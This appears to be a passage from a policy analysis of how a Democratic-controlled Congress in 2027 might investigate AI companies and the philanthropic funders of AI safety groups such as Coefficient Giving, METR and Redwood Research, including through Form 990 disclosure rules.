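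Earlier requests suggest what else Democrats will pursue once they can compel replies. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats sent the questions in August and wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, which they could not arrange without the Republican speaker. The same month, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) complained that they could not force the White House science office to explain a research programme that would spend hundreds of millions of dollars Congress had not appropriated to it. Wyden, the Finance Committee's senior Democrat, will probably be able to demand the Treasury documents that he could only request in September.

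A full inquiry into Coefficient Giving therefore looks less likely in 2027 than it did in 2026. Moskovitz is a large Democratic donor, and many Democrats want stricter rules for AI. Some Democrats also distrust billionaires and agree with Raji about present harms, but none of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson had listed by late November concerned philanthropy.

The funders could still attract attention by accident, as the CIA's foundations did. A committee investigating the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly want to hear from METR and Redwood Research, which also investigated it. Any Republican on the committee could then ask the witnesses who funds them and how much of that money depends on Anthropic's share price.

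Control of the executive branch will not change in January, so the Treasury, the IRS and the Justice Department could still act against the movement whatever Congress does. The new Congress might take up the redesign of Form 990, which already interests both parties. If the new form required charities to disclose more about money from intermediaries, the public could learn who pays for Horizon's fellows without an investigation.
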